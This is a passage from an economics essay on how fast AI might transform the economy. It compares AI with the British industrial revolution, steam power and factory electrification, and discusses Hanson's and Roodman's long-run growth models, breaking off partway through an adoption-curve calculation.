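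Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen fails their test because it has close substitutes. As for the cotton gin, they say they never claimed that only general-purpose technologies are important. They admit that the boundary is vague, but point out that economists also talk about monopolies and competitive industries without an exact boundary between them. This is a good defence of the concept as a tool for building theories, but it is less help to a forecaster, who needs the histories to be similar enough that the delay in one case is a guide to the delay in the next.

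In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tested electricity, the textbook example of a general-purpose technology, by looking at how later patents cited electrical patents. If electricity prompted inventions everywhere, these citations should have come from an unusually wide range of industries. Instead, they came from a narrower range than citations to patents in some other fields, especially chemicals. Electrical patents also received fewer citations, and the citations stopped sooner.

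Bekar and colleagues answer that patents are a poor record of this kind of influence. Someone who patents a vacuum cleaner or a radio doesn't cite the invention of electricity, and many parts of the redesigned factory were never patented. The data also left out computers and communications, two of electricity's most important uses. Their argument is the stronger one, but they also claim that failing to find the six characteristics in a technology could never prove that it isn't general-purpose, because further research might still find them. At most, they say, it would make the technology's status as general-purpose dubious. If so little can count against calling a technology general-purpose, then learning that AI is one tells us less than it seems to.

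In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (2024), Simone Vannuccini and Ekaterina Prytkova argue that AI is better understood as a large technical system than as a general-purpose technology. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "large technical system" for electricity networks. Such a system has many parts that have to develop together, and Hughes stressed that the part furthest behind holds back the rest. For AI, the parts include data, algorithms and chips. On this view, a hospital that is ready to reorganise might still have to wait because there is not enough computing power or usable data.

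Even defenders of the category reject the prediction people most often draw from it, that a new general-purpose technology must first slow the economy down and then speed it up. Some early theoretical models implied this, but according to Bekar and colleagues, they got that result by assuming that only one such technology is in use at a time and that everyone can foresee its value from the start. Two of those colleagues, Carlaw and Lipsey, built a model in 2011 without those assumptions. In their simulations, the arrival of a new general-purpose technology had no consistent connection with a slowdown or a surge, because several were usually developing at once and their effects tended to cancel out. But when the researchers stopped new ones from arriving, growth gradually slowed and eventually ceased.

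The historical record is mixed too. Some researchers find a slowdown and a surge in productivity around electricity and computing, but Ristuccia and Solomou found only modest gains from electricity. Railways and biotechnology showed no clear pattern. Lasers spread into shops, hospitals and observatories without disrupting the economy. Bekar and colleagues think this is because lasers fitted into existing ways of working.

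So if the critics are right, nobody can infer from the label "general-purpose technology" that AI's benefits will take 40 years, or that productivity has to fall first. But the evidence about complementary investment doesn't depend on the label. The hospitals with medical records and the factories with defect-spotting cameras had trouble adapting.

When AI fits into existing work, as lasers did at supermarket checkouts, its benefits can arrive almost as soon as people adopt it. Uses that need new procedures, new skills and a new division of labour are likely to take years to bring benefits, and some of their adopters will lose money and give up. How soon the whole economy benefits depends on how much of AI's value lies in these harder uses and how fast firms can make the changes.

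## AI as a change comparable to the industrial revolution

A general-purpose technology can transform most industries and still leave the economy growing no faster than before. Electricity and computing arguably did this, helping to sustain the growth rate that people had come to see as normal since the industrial revolution. Comparing AI with the industrial revolution itself implies that AI could raise that normal rate.

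*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) lists steam engines, electricity and computing as examples of steady progress, and asks whether AI will follow them or be a "genuine singularity" that makes familiar trends and laws obsolete. The industrial revolution fits neither description well, because it broke the old trends but took generations to do so.

### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky wanted the term "transformative AI" to describe AI's effect on the world, regardless of how its abilities compare with a person's. A system that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments would count if it sped up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did.

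"Comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with three tests. AI has to pass only one. It passes the first if it does everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives a change on this scale. It passes the second if it can do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what it costs to employ people. It passes the third if it drives the change directly, as surveillance or autonomous weapons could.

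The jobs test is the only one that doesn't depend on how big the resulting change is. It measures what AI can do, not what people use it for, so AI could pass it long before the economy changed much if employers were slow to adopt AI. Karnofsky accepts that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

Muehlhauser charted six measures for Open Philanthropy's note on the term: life expectancy, output per person, extreme poverty, energy use per person, the capacity to make war, and political freedom. A "fourth industrial revolution" that changed these measures only as much as electricity or computers did would fall well short of the definition. Muehlhauser argues elsewhere that even a universal cure for cancer would probably matter vastly less than AI that could automate most human labour.

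### Three levels of transformation

Other writers soon used "transformative" more loosely. For example, the political scientist Michael Horowitz applied it to any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to clear up the confusion by distinguishing three levels of transformation.

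| Level | Criteria | Historical example | How AI might reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons and warfare | Mass surveillance; drone swarms |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Language models that let people run machines by talking to them |
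| Radically transformative | The same breadth, and extreme enough to shift measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together replace most current jobs |

A change is practically irreversible if no group, however motivated and well equipped, could undo it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that getting rid of electricity now would probably kill a great many people, because hospitals and trade depend on it. A radical change can also reverse a trend that people had thought irreversible.

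They call their middle level "transformative AI", although Karnofsky's definition of that term matches their top level. Readers therefore have to check whether a writer using the term expects a change on the scale of electricity or of the industrial revolution.

AI need not go through the levels in order. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading to broader change, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think a radical change could arrive without smaller ones as a warning. They also found no agreement among historians that any single technology has caused a radical change. Such changes seem to come from clusters of technologies. They argue that AI might still cause one because it is a method that produces a cluster, including language processing, computer vision and robotics.

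### Why replacing labour would be different

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology, and that such technologies typically change economies, armies and politics very gradually and in stages. But if AI eventually replaced human labour in most domains, he expects changes most comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. AI could therefore bring gradual change for decades, as electricity did, followed by much larger change.

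Labour has this special importance because it limits growth. A country can build more machines by saving more, but its population grows slowly. In the formula Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a), with a at one third, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26%, whereas doubling both would double output. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that economic doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machine intelligence can substitute for human labour.

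The next premise is that AI could supply labour that can be increased in the same way as capital. A firm could double this labour by buying twice as many chips and running twice as many copies. Suppose machines and AI systems worth $100 trillion do all the work in an economy and produce $40 trillion a year. The economy invests a quarter of that, $10 trillion, and half of the investment replaces worn-out equipment. The other $5 trillion increases the stock by 5%, and because no shortage of workers limits production, output also grows by 5% each year.

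Better technology could therefore change the growth rate. If it doubles what the same equipment produces, output rises to $80 trillion and investment to $20 trillion, of which $5 trillion still goes to replacing equipment. The economy then grows by 15% every year. If production still depended on human workers, a single improvement like this would raise output but not permanently raise its growth rate, because there would be too few people to operate the extra machines.

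Technology might also improve faster. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (published when the organisation was called Open Philanthropy) describes a feedback loop that operated until about 1880. More output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. If AI could replace people in research as well as production, extra output could pay for extra AI systems, which would produce more ideas, and growth would keep accelerating.

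How much of this happens depends on how nearly complete the replacement is. In the same formula, with a fixed population, output per person eventually grows at a rate of

g / (1 − a)

where g is the growth of total factor productivity and a is the share of income that goes to machines and AI. If g is 1%, output per person grows by 1.5% a year when a is one third. If AI took over the tasks that earn half of all wages, a would rise to two thirds and growth to 3%. It would reach 10% only when machines and AI earned nine tenths of all income. AI could therefore pass Karnofsky's jobs test while growth merely doubled. Even that may be generous, because the formula assumes that plentiful machines can largely make up for scarce people, and some human tasks may be harder bottlenecks.

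Katja Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, calls AI "the industrialization of cognitive labor". Until recently, almost all useful thinking came from human brains, which are slow to multiply and expensive to hire. A larger population supplies more thinking but also needs more of it. Grace compares the change to the shift from gathering wild plants to growing them.

Grace also considers power, which growth figures don't measure. Everyone is born with one brain, and most people keep some of its work for themselves, to follow politics or negotiate on their own behalf. AI labour, however, could belong to a few owners. Unlike steam engines, AI systems could also be agents with their own goals, which Grace calls "new guys". For these reasons, the industrial revolution may be an incomplete guide to AI even if the scale of change is similar.

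### Hanson's growth modes

If the growth rate has jumped before, the earlier jumps may show how large the next one would be. The economist Robin Hanson tried this approach in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which modelled two million years of estimated world output as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly constant rate. A May 2000 revision gives these results for the version he preferred.

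| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The date for industry looks odd because Hanson's formula allows for slow transitions. It combines the output of the old mode, x, with that of the new one, y:

(x^p + y^p)^(1/p)

The faster mode takes over abruptly when p is large, but growth rises gradually from the old rate to the new when p is close to zero. The p estimated from the data was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and only 0.094 for industry, which helped farming as well as replacing it. On this account, the industrial revolution was still under way in 2000, which is why world output was doubling about every 15 years rather than every 6.3.

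Output doubled about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast again under industry. If the next mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode at first raises the growth rate by only 6%, equivalent to a rise from 4% to 4.24%, but within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

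Hanson's own paper contains good reason to distrust the figure. A simpler model, which added four growth modes together, fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it gave possible doubling times from under three weeks to four years. A four-year doubling time means growth of about 19% a year, which would be extremely fast but is a very different forecast from doubling in three weeks.

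The timing is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, its successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120. When Hanson fitted his preferred model only to data up to 1900, it got the industrial doubling time nearly right but put the industrial takeover about 40 years later. He concluded that the model's dates were less reliable than its growth rates. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction.

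World output has grown more slowly since 2000 than the preferred model predicted. At the midpoint of a transition, the model's formula gives growth halfway between the old and new rates, so output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years by 2020. It took 19 years to double after 2000. Hanson had already become more cautious. In May 2000 he wrote that the economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century, but in the final version, quoted in Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, he wrote only that it "could". The abstract of the December 2000 version says that the data "weakly" suggest a doubling time of days.

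### The dispute over long-run growth data

Other researchers fit a smooth acceleration instead of separate modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used a model that is roughly

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Using figures back to 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55. Every time output doubles, the growth rate then rises by 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. If one doubling took 20 years, the next would take about 14 and the one after that about 9, and infinitely many would fit into 63 years.

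When Roodman added random shocks to his model, the median date for infinite output was 2047. He doesn't take this literally, since it "collides with the laws of physics". It also doesn't fit the record of the richest economies, such as the United States, where output per person has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. He concludes that the world economy is probably less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse as well as take off.

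In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made an earlier forecast of this kind. They fitted an accelerating curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date is now weeks away, but population growth has slowed to about 1% a year.

Ben Garfinkel doubts that the ancient data can support any such curve. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he tested the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Much of the evidence comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC rest on one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The most reliable datasets were, if anything, slightly at odds with steady acceleration. Garfinkel is confident that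 growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a single jump explains this at least as well as a long-standing trend. He also suspects that Kremer's theory overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times.

In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. But he argued that growth in separate steps needs more assumptions than smooth acceleration and is a poor fit to the data after 1500, the only data Garfinkel trusts. Roodman commented that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, but that any value above zero leads to runaway growth if it continues. Separate steps don't rule out runaway growth either, because in Hanson's model each new mode could bring on the next one sooner.

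Yet Roodman also said that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that he would put "significant weight" on all those episodes being in the past. His model predicted the industrial revolution poorly, giving only about a 10% chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820.

Garfinkel seems right that the ancient figures are too poor to support a forecast, and this weakens Hanson's extrapolation as much as Roodman's. But poor data aren't evidence that growth will stay at 2%. Growth rose a great deal at least once, and economists can't say with confidence why it has been so steady since. The case for another rise therefore depends mainly on the argument about labour, which doesn't rely on the ancient figures.

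### Lock-in and speed

A change can become almost inevitable long before most people feel it. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy says it sees a decent chance that developments in AI will have "locked in" a change as large as the industrial revolution within the next few decades, though it doesn't necessarily expect AI to have had its full effect by then. Its example is 1810, when the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may already have been practically guaranteed, although most of it was still to come. A statistician at the time would have seen little sign of it, since steam contributed to growth mainly after 1830.

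The distinction affects how to judge forecasts. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Ordinary growth figures in 2036 would not prove that such AI hadn't arrived, because the forecast was about AI's development, and the economic effects could come later. This reasoning is sound, but it makes the forecast hard to test. People can now argue about whether a transformation was already guaranteed in 1810 because they know what followed. Nobody living then could reliably tell a guaranteed transformation from a promising start, and Open Philanthropy doesn't offer a way to do so for AI.

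A change does not have to be quick to meet the definition of transformative AI. Karnofsky mentions speed only as a possibility: "(and possibly quickly)". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave the timescale as a question for further research, though they think AI could match electricity's effects in much less time than electricity took to produce them, because so many computer systems already use AI.

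A very large change could be too slow to notice. If AI raised annual growth from 2% to 4% evenly over a century, output would end up about 2.6 times as large as it would have been at a steady 2%, which many people would call transformative. But growth would rise by only 0.02 percentage points a year, far less than it normally varies from year to year.

The case for a fast transition also assumes that AI labour will become plentiful quickly and do most of the work that made earlier transitions slow, such as inventing complementary technologies, building equipment and reorganising firms. AI that speeds up AI research would help increase the supply of AI labour, but firms would still have to put that labour to work. In his reply to Garfinkel, Christiano sketched a possible fast transition in which an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up a tenth of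 the economy, it is adding 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it is adding 10. If it doubled every 15 years instead, it would add only about half a point at that size.

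## How fast the British industrial revolution was

The British industrial revolution was slow, and economic historians now think it was slower than they used to believe. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) compares two generations of estimates. In those from the early 1980s, output grew by 2.7% a year between 1801 and 1830, and total factor productivity by 1.3%. In the newer ones, the rates are about 1.6% and 0.2%. The table gives the newer growth estimates, in per cent a year.

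| Period | Output | Output per hour worked | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.06 | 1.34 |

Output growth took about a century to rise from 0.7% a year to 2.4%. Before 1830, most of it came from a growing population working more hours in total. Productivity grew fastest between 1856 and 1873, decades after the period that people usually call the industrial revolution. (Crafts's figures for capital and hours in 1830 to 1856 imply productivity growth of 0.56% rather than 0.46%, so one number in that row is probably a misprint.)

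Output per person grew even more slowly. *British economic growth*, which gives annual estimates from 1270 to 1870, puts its growth at 0.48% a year in Britain after 1700, compared with 0.20% in England before then. Even at the faster rate, output per person takes about 145 years to double.

Older estimates of British industrial growth were too high, partly because they gave cotton and iron too much weight. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, describe an index of industrial production that Walther Hoffmann published in 1955. His data covered only 56% of industry, so he scaled everything up to represent the whole. This almost doubled the weight of cotton and iron, although the missing industries grew much more slowly. Later researchers scaled up only the slower industries. Industrial growth still accelerates in the corrected figures,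 but gradually, from about 1740 to 1840. Crafts (2021), reviewing the whole field in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, also finds a gradual acceleration rather than a "take-off".

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calculates productivity growth for 1830 to 1860 in two ways. He first takes output growth and subtracts the growth of labour, capital and land, each multiplied by roughly its share of national income:

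2.3 − (0.6 × 1.3) − (0.3 × 2.9) − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.64

As a check, he averages the growth of wages, profit rates and land rents, using the same weights. The two methods should agree, because if an economy gets more output from the same inputs, somebody must receive the extra income. The second method puts productivity growth at 0.83% a year. Productivity growth had therefore reached only 0.6% to 0.8% a year 60 to 90 years after Watt's patent, and Crafts calls even that rate "unprecedented".

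### Steam's share of the growth

Steam was the most famous technology of the period, but its gains came mainly after 1830. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measured two ways in which steam engines raised output per worker. Workers had more steam power to work with, and the power itself became cheaper. For each period, the calculation is

contribution = (engines' share of income × growth of horsepower per worker) + (cost saving as a share of output ÷ years)

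Between 1870 and 1910, the profit that owners earned from steam engines was 2.2% of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. Over the same period, the annual cost of a horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Britain had 9.659 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the saving was about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of output. Spread over forty years, that adds 0.05 points a year, for a total of 0.14.

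Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships. The table shows how many percentage points each added to annual growth in output per worker.

| | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary engines | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Railways | – | – | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Steamships | – | – | Negligible | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| **All steam** | **0.01** | **0.02** | **0.20** | **0.41** | **0.31** |

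Steam horsepower per worker grew by about 4% a year from the beginning, but this added little to economic growth because income from steam engines was only 0.1% of national income before 1800 and 0.4% between 1800 and 1830. Britain had about 5,000 steam horsepower in 1760, 35,000 in 1800 and 165,000 in 1830, when steam had only just caught up with water power. By 1870 it had 2.06 million. Even then, mines and cotton mills used almost half of it, and farms and most services hardly used any.

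Steam's contribution to economic growth peaked between 1850 and 1870, about a century after James Watt patented his engine in 1769. Most of that peak came from railways, and the first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, only 20 to 40 years before the peak. The length of the delay therefore depends on whether it is counted from Watt's engine or from railways, the invention that made the most difference. Forecasters face the same choice when they decide whether to date AI from the first neural networks or from ChatGPT.

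These accounts leave out some indirect benefits, such as better factory layouts, but Crafts thinks that including them would probably make steam's impact look even later. The famous textile machines, for example, were originally designed for other kinds of power. The accounts may also overstate steam's contribution. If the owners of engines and railways could have earned the same return on other investments, only the cost savings count, and the peak contribution falls by about half, to 0.21 points a year. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) cites an estimate that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

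### Waiting for high-pressure steam

The engines in use before Watt burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. Watt's engine, which ran on low-pressure steam, burned 12.5. Steam at high pressure is hotter and does more work as it expands, so high-pressure engines needed less fuel for the same power. They burned about 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and about 2 in the early twentieth.

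Engineers in Cornwall were already using high-pressure steam in the early nineteenth century, because coal was very expensive there and the tin mines needed a lot of power. The cotton mills of Lancashire didn't copy them, because coal was much cheaper there, the new engines cost more to install, and a mill needed a reliable source of power. High pressure made economic sense for mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more work into developing it after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it saved fuel.

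The cost of steam power fell on the same timetable. In a typical Manchester mill, a steam horsepower cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then £13.4 in 1850 and £8 in 1870. Steam took even longer to become profitable on long sea voyages, because the coal took up cargo space. A steamship crossed the Atlantic without stopping in 1838, but in 1870 steam voyages of more than about 3,500 miles were still unprofitable.

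Much of the delay in adopting steam came from the engine itself, rather than from mill owners being slow to see its value. For decades, water power was a sensible choice. Crafts points out that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's law, the rapid and regular improvement in computer chips. If AI keeps getting better and cheaper quickly, the technology itself should delay adoption much less than steam did, though firms would still have to reorganise.

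### Did workers have to wait for the gains?

Robert Allen called the early decades of the nineteenth century, when wages lagged behind output, "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who had accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey later used Allen's work as a warning about AI, writing that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%.

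Crafts thinks this contrast is far too strong. Allen's own wage series rises by 18% over those years, and better data show a 38% rise in output per worker. From 1770 to 1840, output per worker rose by 44% and workers' earnings, adjusted for the cost of living, rose by 27%. By 1850 output per worker was 54% above its 1770 level and earnings were 49% above theirs, so the gap had mostly closed.

He also disagrees about who received the gains. Labour's share of national income is

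labour's share = (w/p) / (Y/L)

where w is the average wage, p is the price of everything the country produces, and Y/L is output per worker. Allen did not have a good series for p, so he used workers' cost of living instead. But cotton cloth and other British exports were getting cheaper quickly, which did less for the cost of living than for the price of British output as a whole. With the right prices, labour's share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Allen had it falling to 44.4%. Profits did rise, from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but landowners' rents fell by almost as much, from 22% to 8.5%. On this account, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did.

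Crafts's case on income shares is stronger than Allen's because he had price data that Allen lacked. But workers lived on what their wages could buy, which by his figures rose only 14% between 1770 and 1830, while output per worker rose 25%. The wage data are uncertain. Two other series, which Crafts sees no good reason to prefer, show real earnings rising 35% and 46.5% between 1780 and 1840. If the higher one is right, wages outpaced output and there was no pause over the period as a whole.

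Even slow wage growth was an achievement at the time. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13% a year, more than twice the rate that the earlier economy could support without wages falling. Under the old relationship between population and wages, wages would have fallen by about 25% by 1820. Instead, real earnings rose by about 12%.

### A new way of inventing

Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the industrial revolution was revolutionary despite slow growth because its essence was the "invention of a new method of invention", which raised technological progress in the long run. Broadberry and de Pleijt (2021), in *Capital and economic growth in Britain, 1270–1870*, identify two earlier spurts of growth, in the late fourteenth and late seventeenth centuries. According to the historian Joel Mokyr, innovation this time didn't run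 into diminishing returns and fizzle out.

In his paper on wages, Crafts describes how people used early scientific methods to find out what worked and made the knowledge available to others, who then improved on the original breakthroughs. Half of the most important patents granted between 1702 and 1841 (the top 0.5%) had appeared by 1794, but half of all patents in the period came after 1823. Most of the great inventions came first, and a much larger number of small improvements made them profitable.

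A better method of invention raises the growth rate, so its effect on output is small at first. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year makes output only about 5% higher after a decade, and a war or a few bad harvests could easily hide the difference.

Crafts thinks AI may be the basis for a fourth industrial revolution because it could make research and development more productive. This is a stronger claim than calling AI the next general-purpose technology. The gains could still take a long time to arrive, since the method behind the British industrial revolution took decades to noticeably raise productivity.

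### "As large as" and "as fast as"

Steam was adding only about a hundredth of a percentage point to annual growth by 1800, so there is no reason to expect an early boom from AI even if its effects will be as large as the industrial revolution's. Weak productivity figures in AI's first years are therefore poor evidence against an eventual change of that size.

A forecast that AI will transform the economy as fast as the industrial revolution did implies gradual change. Annual growth in British output rose by about 1.7 percentage points over a century, or less than 0.02 points a year. Nadella's later remark that growth took some 70 years to appear fits this record much better than his 10% benchmark. People who expect AI to transform the economy within a decade can't cite the industrial revolution as evidence for that speed, and have to explain why AI would be much faster. Hassabis explicitly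 expects ten times the speed. Output per hour in Britain rose about 2.25-fold between 1760 and 1873, and the same rise in a tenth of the time would require growth of more than 7% a year.

### Fast sectors inside a slow total

The main objection to the gradual picture is that national averages hide what happened in particular industries and towns. Crafts's 2002 paper has some of the best evidence for this. Between 1780 and 1860, total factor productivity grew by 0.56% a year, and cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways contributed 0.34 percentage points of that. Over the same years, the capital stock grew about 24-fold in cotton and 40-fold in iron. Yet in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of workers, so a cotton town could change completely while most of the country worked much as before.

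Handloom weavers' fortunes swung the most sharply. Machines first sped up spinning, which made yarn cheap and plentiful and gave home weavers more work. According to the figures in Crafts, weavers' pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Then the power loom arrived, and by 1830 their pay had fallen back to 75 pence. The number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 by 1850.

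Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports that one power loom could do the work of 10 to 20 handweavers, and that family earnings in two Lancashire towns halved in the five years from 1814. Nationally, output per worker was slightly lower in 1820 than in 1810, so the technological upheaval was not visible in the productivity figures.

The economist David Ricardo had seen displaced spinners find work as weavers, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book admitting that machinery could harm workers. A technology's early effect on an occupation can evidently be the opposite of its later effect, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that find AI helping its users.

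New jobs did appear in the economy as a whole. The share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, which summarises Crafts's research on AI, describes a change in the kinds of work people did rather than a massive loss of employment. But that change took about two generations, and a weaver in 1814 had about five years to adjust.

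## How fast electricity, computers and other technologies spread

Electricity raised productivity sooner than steam had, but American factories still took about forty years to gain much from it. People who expect AI to pay off slowly usually cite those factories, whose history is unusually well documented. Computers later partly repeated this pattern, and economists have estimated how quickly dozens of other technologies reached different countries.

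### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

Before electricity, a factory usually had a single water wheel or steam engine. It turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) describes this system and what replaced it, using engineering journals of the time. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if the engine broke down the whole factory could stop. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required. The belts passed between floors through holes in the ceiling, which also let fires spread.

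At first, factory owners used electric motors to turn the old shafts. This often saved money in a small workshop, which could replace its own small steam engine with electricity from a power station's large one. A small engine burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while a large one could run on 1.5. But nothing changed on the factory floor. In some textile mills, one large motor drove more than a thousand looms.

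Engineers then divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft, a system called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Group drive let a factory shut down one department while the others kept working, and put machines that did related jobs together. A South Carolina textile mill built in 1893 accepted General Electric's proposal for 17 motors on the ceiling, although it was the most expensive bid. The motors kept dirt out of the air and didn't give off sparks, which were dangerous in a room full of lint.

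Finally, each machine got its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive, and the shafts disappeared. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that its advantages went well beyond saving fuel. Walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so owners could put up light, single-storey buildings. They could also arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials moved through the plant faster, and workers could alter one section without stopping the rest.

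### Why owners waited

The engineer H. C. Spaulding was already recommending group drive in 1891, yet it was still the fashionable system just before the 1920s, when unit drive took over. Part of the delay came from the electricity supply. Power didn't become much cheaper in real terms until 1914 to 1917, when large regional power stations overtook factories' own generators. But David and Wright attribute most of the delay to the old factories, which still worked and were not worth replacing.

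Suppose an old steam-driven plant makes a chair for 90 cents, including 50 cents in wages. The owner has already paid for the building, so there are no other costs. A new electric plant could make the chair for 70 cents, including 30 cents in wages, but the owner would need another 30 cents per chair to recover the cost of building the plant, for a total of a dollar. Replacing the old plant would therefore add 10 cents to the cost of each chair, even though the new one is cheaper to run. A firm that needs extra capacity would still choose electricity, because it would have to pay for a new building either way.

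Devine's figures fit this explanation. Between 1899 and 1919, the total capacity of electric motors in American factories grew from 0.5 million to 15.6 million horsepower, while that of steam engines driving machines directly also grew, from 8 million to 11.5 million. Electricity was mostly powering new capacity rather than replacing steam. Owners didn't get rid of steam engines on a large scale until the 1920s, and by 1929 6.9 million horsepower remained.

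### The productivity surge of the 1920s

For about three decades before 1919, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year. Over the next ten years it rose by 76%, or 5.8% a year. By Devine's figures, factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital.

The improvement was also broad, with productivity growth speeding up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing. The exception, transport equipment, had already had an outstanding decade. David and Wright use the economist Arnold Harberger's comparison, in which productivity can grow like yeast, evenly throughout, or like mushrooms, which pop up in odd places. Harberger found the mushroom pattern in the 1970s and 1980s, but growth in the 1920s looked more like yeast, as one would expect if it came from a technology that every factory used.

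Rising wages, however, also helped electricity spread. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and new laws prevented it from resuming. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices in general, than they had been ten years earlier. This gave owners a reason to replace plants that used a lot of labour. In the chair example, if building costs stay the same, a 60% rise in wages raises the old plant's cost to $1.20 and the new plant's to $1.18. Replacing the old plant now pays, even though electricity is no better than before.

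Ford's methods of mass production were spreading at the same time, and Devine mentions the rise of large companies run by professional managers. The industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital, which suggests that electricity contributed, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from those of the other changes. David and Wright add in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), a revised version of their paper, that a new technology's impact typically depends on coincidences of timing like these. If so, the forty-year delay was partly an accident of American history, and forecasters shouldn't assume the same delay for other technologies.

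The surge was also smaller outside the factories. Total factor productivity in the whole private economy rose by 22% over the decade, or about 2% a year. That was very good for a decade, but far below the annual growth of 10% or more that some people expect from AI.

### Fitting the adoption curve

Factory electrification is a convenient case for trying out the logistic curve. If adoption follows this curve and f is the share adopted so far, the logarithm of f/(1 − f) rises in a straight line whose slope is the steepness, k, so two dates are enough to calculate k. In Devine's figures, electric motors supplied 4.82% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899 and 53.1% in 1919. Therefore

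k = [ln(0.531/0.469) − ln(0.0482/0.9518)] / 20 = 0.155

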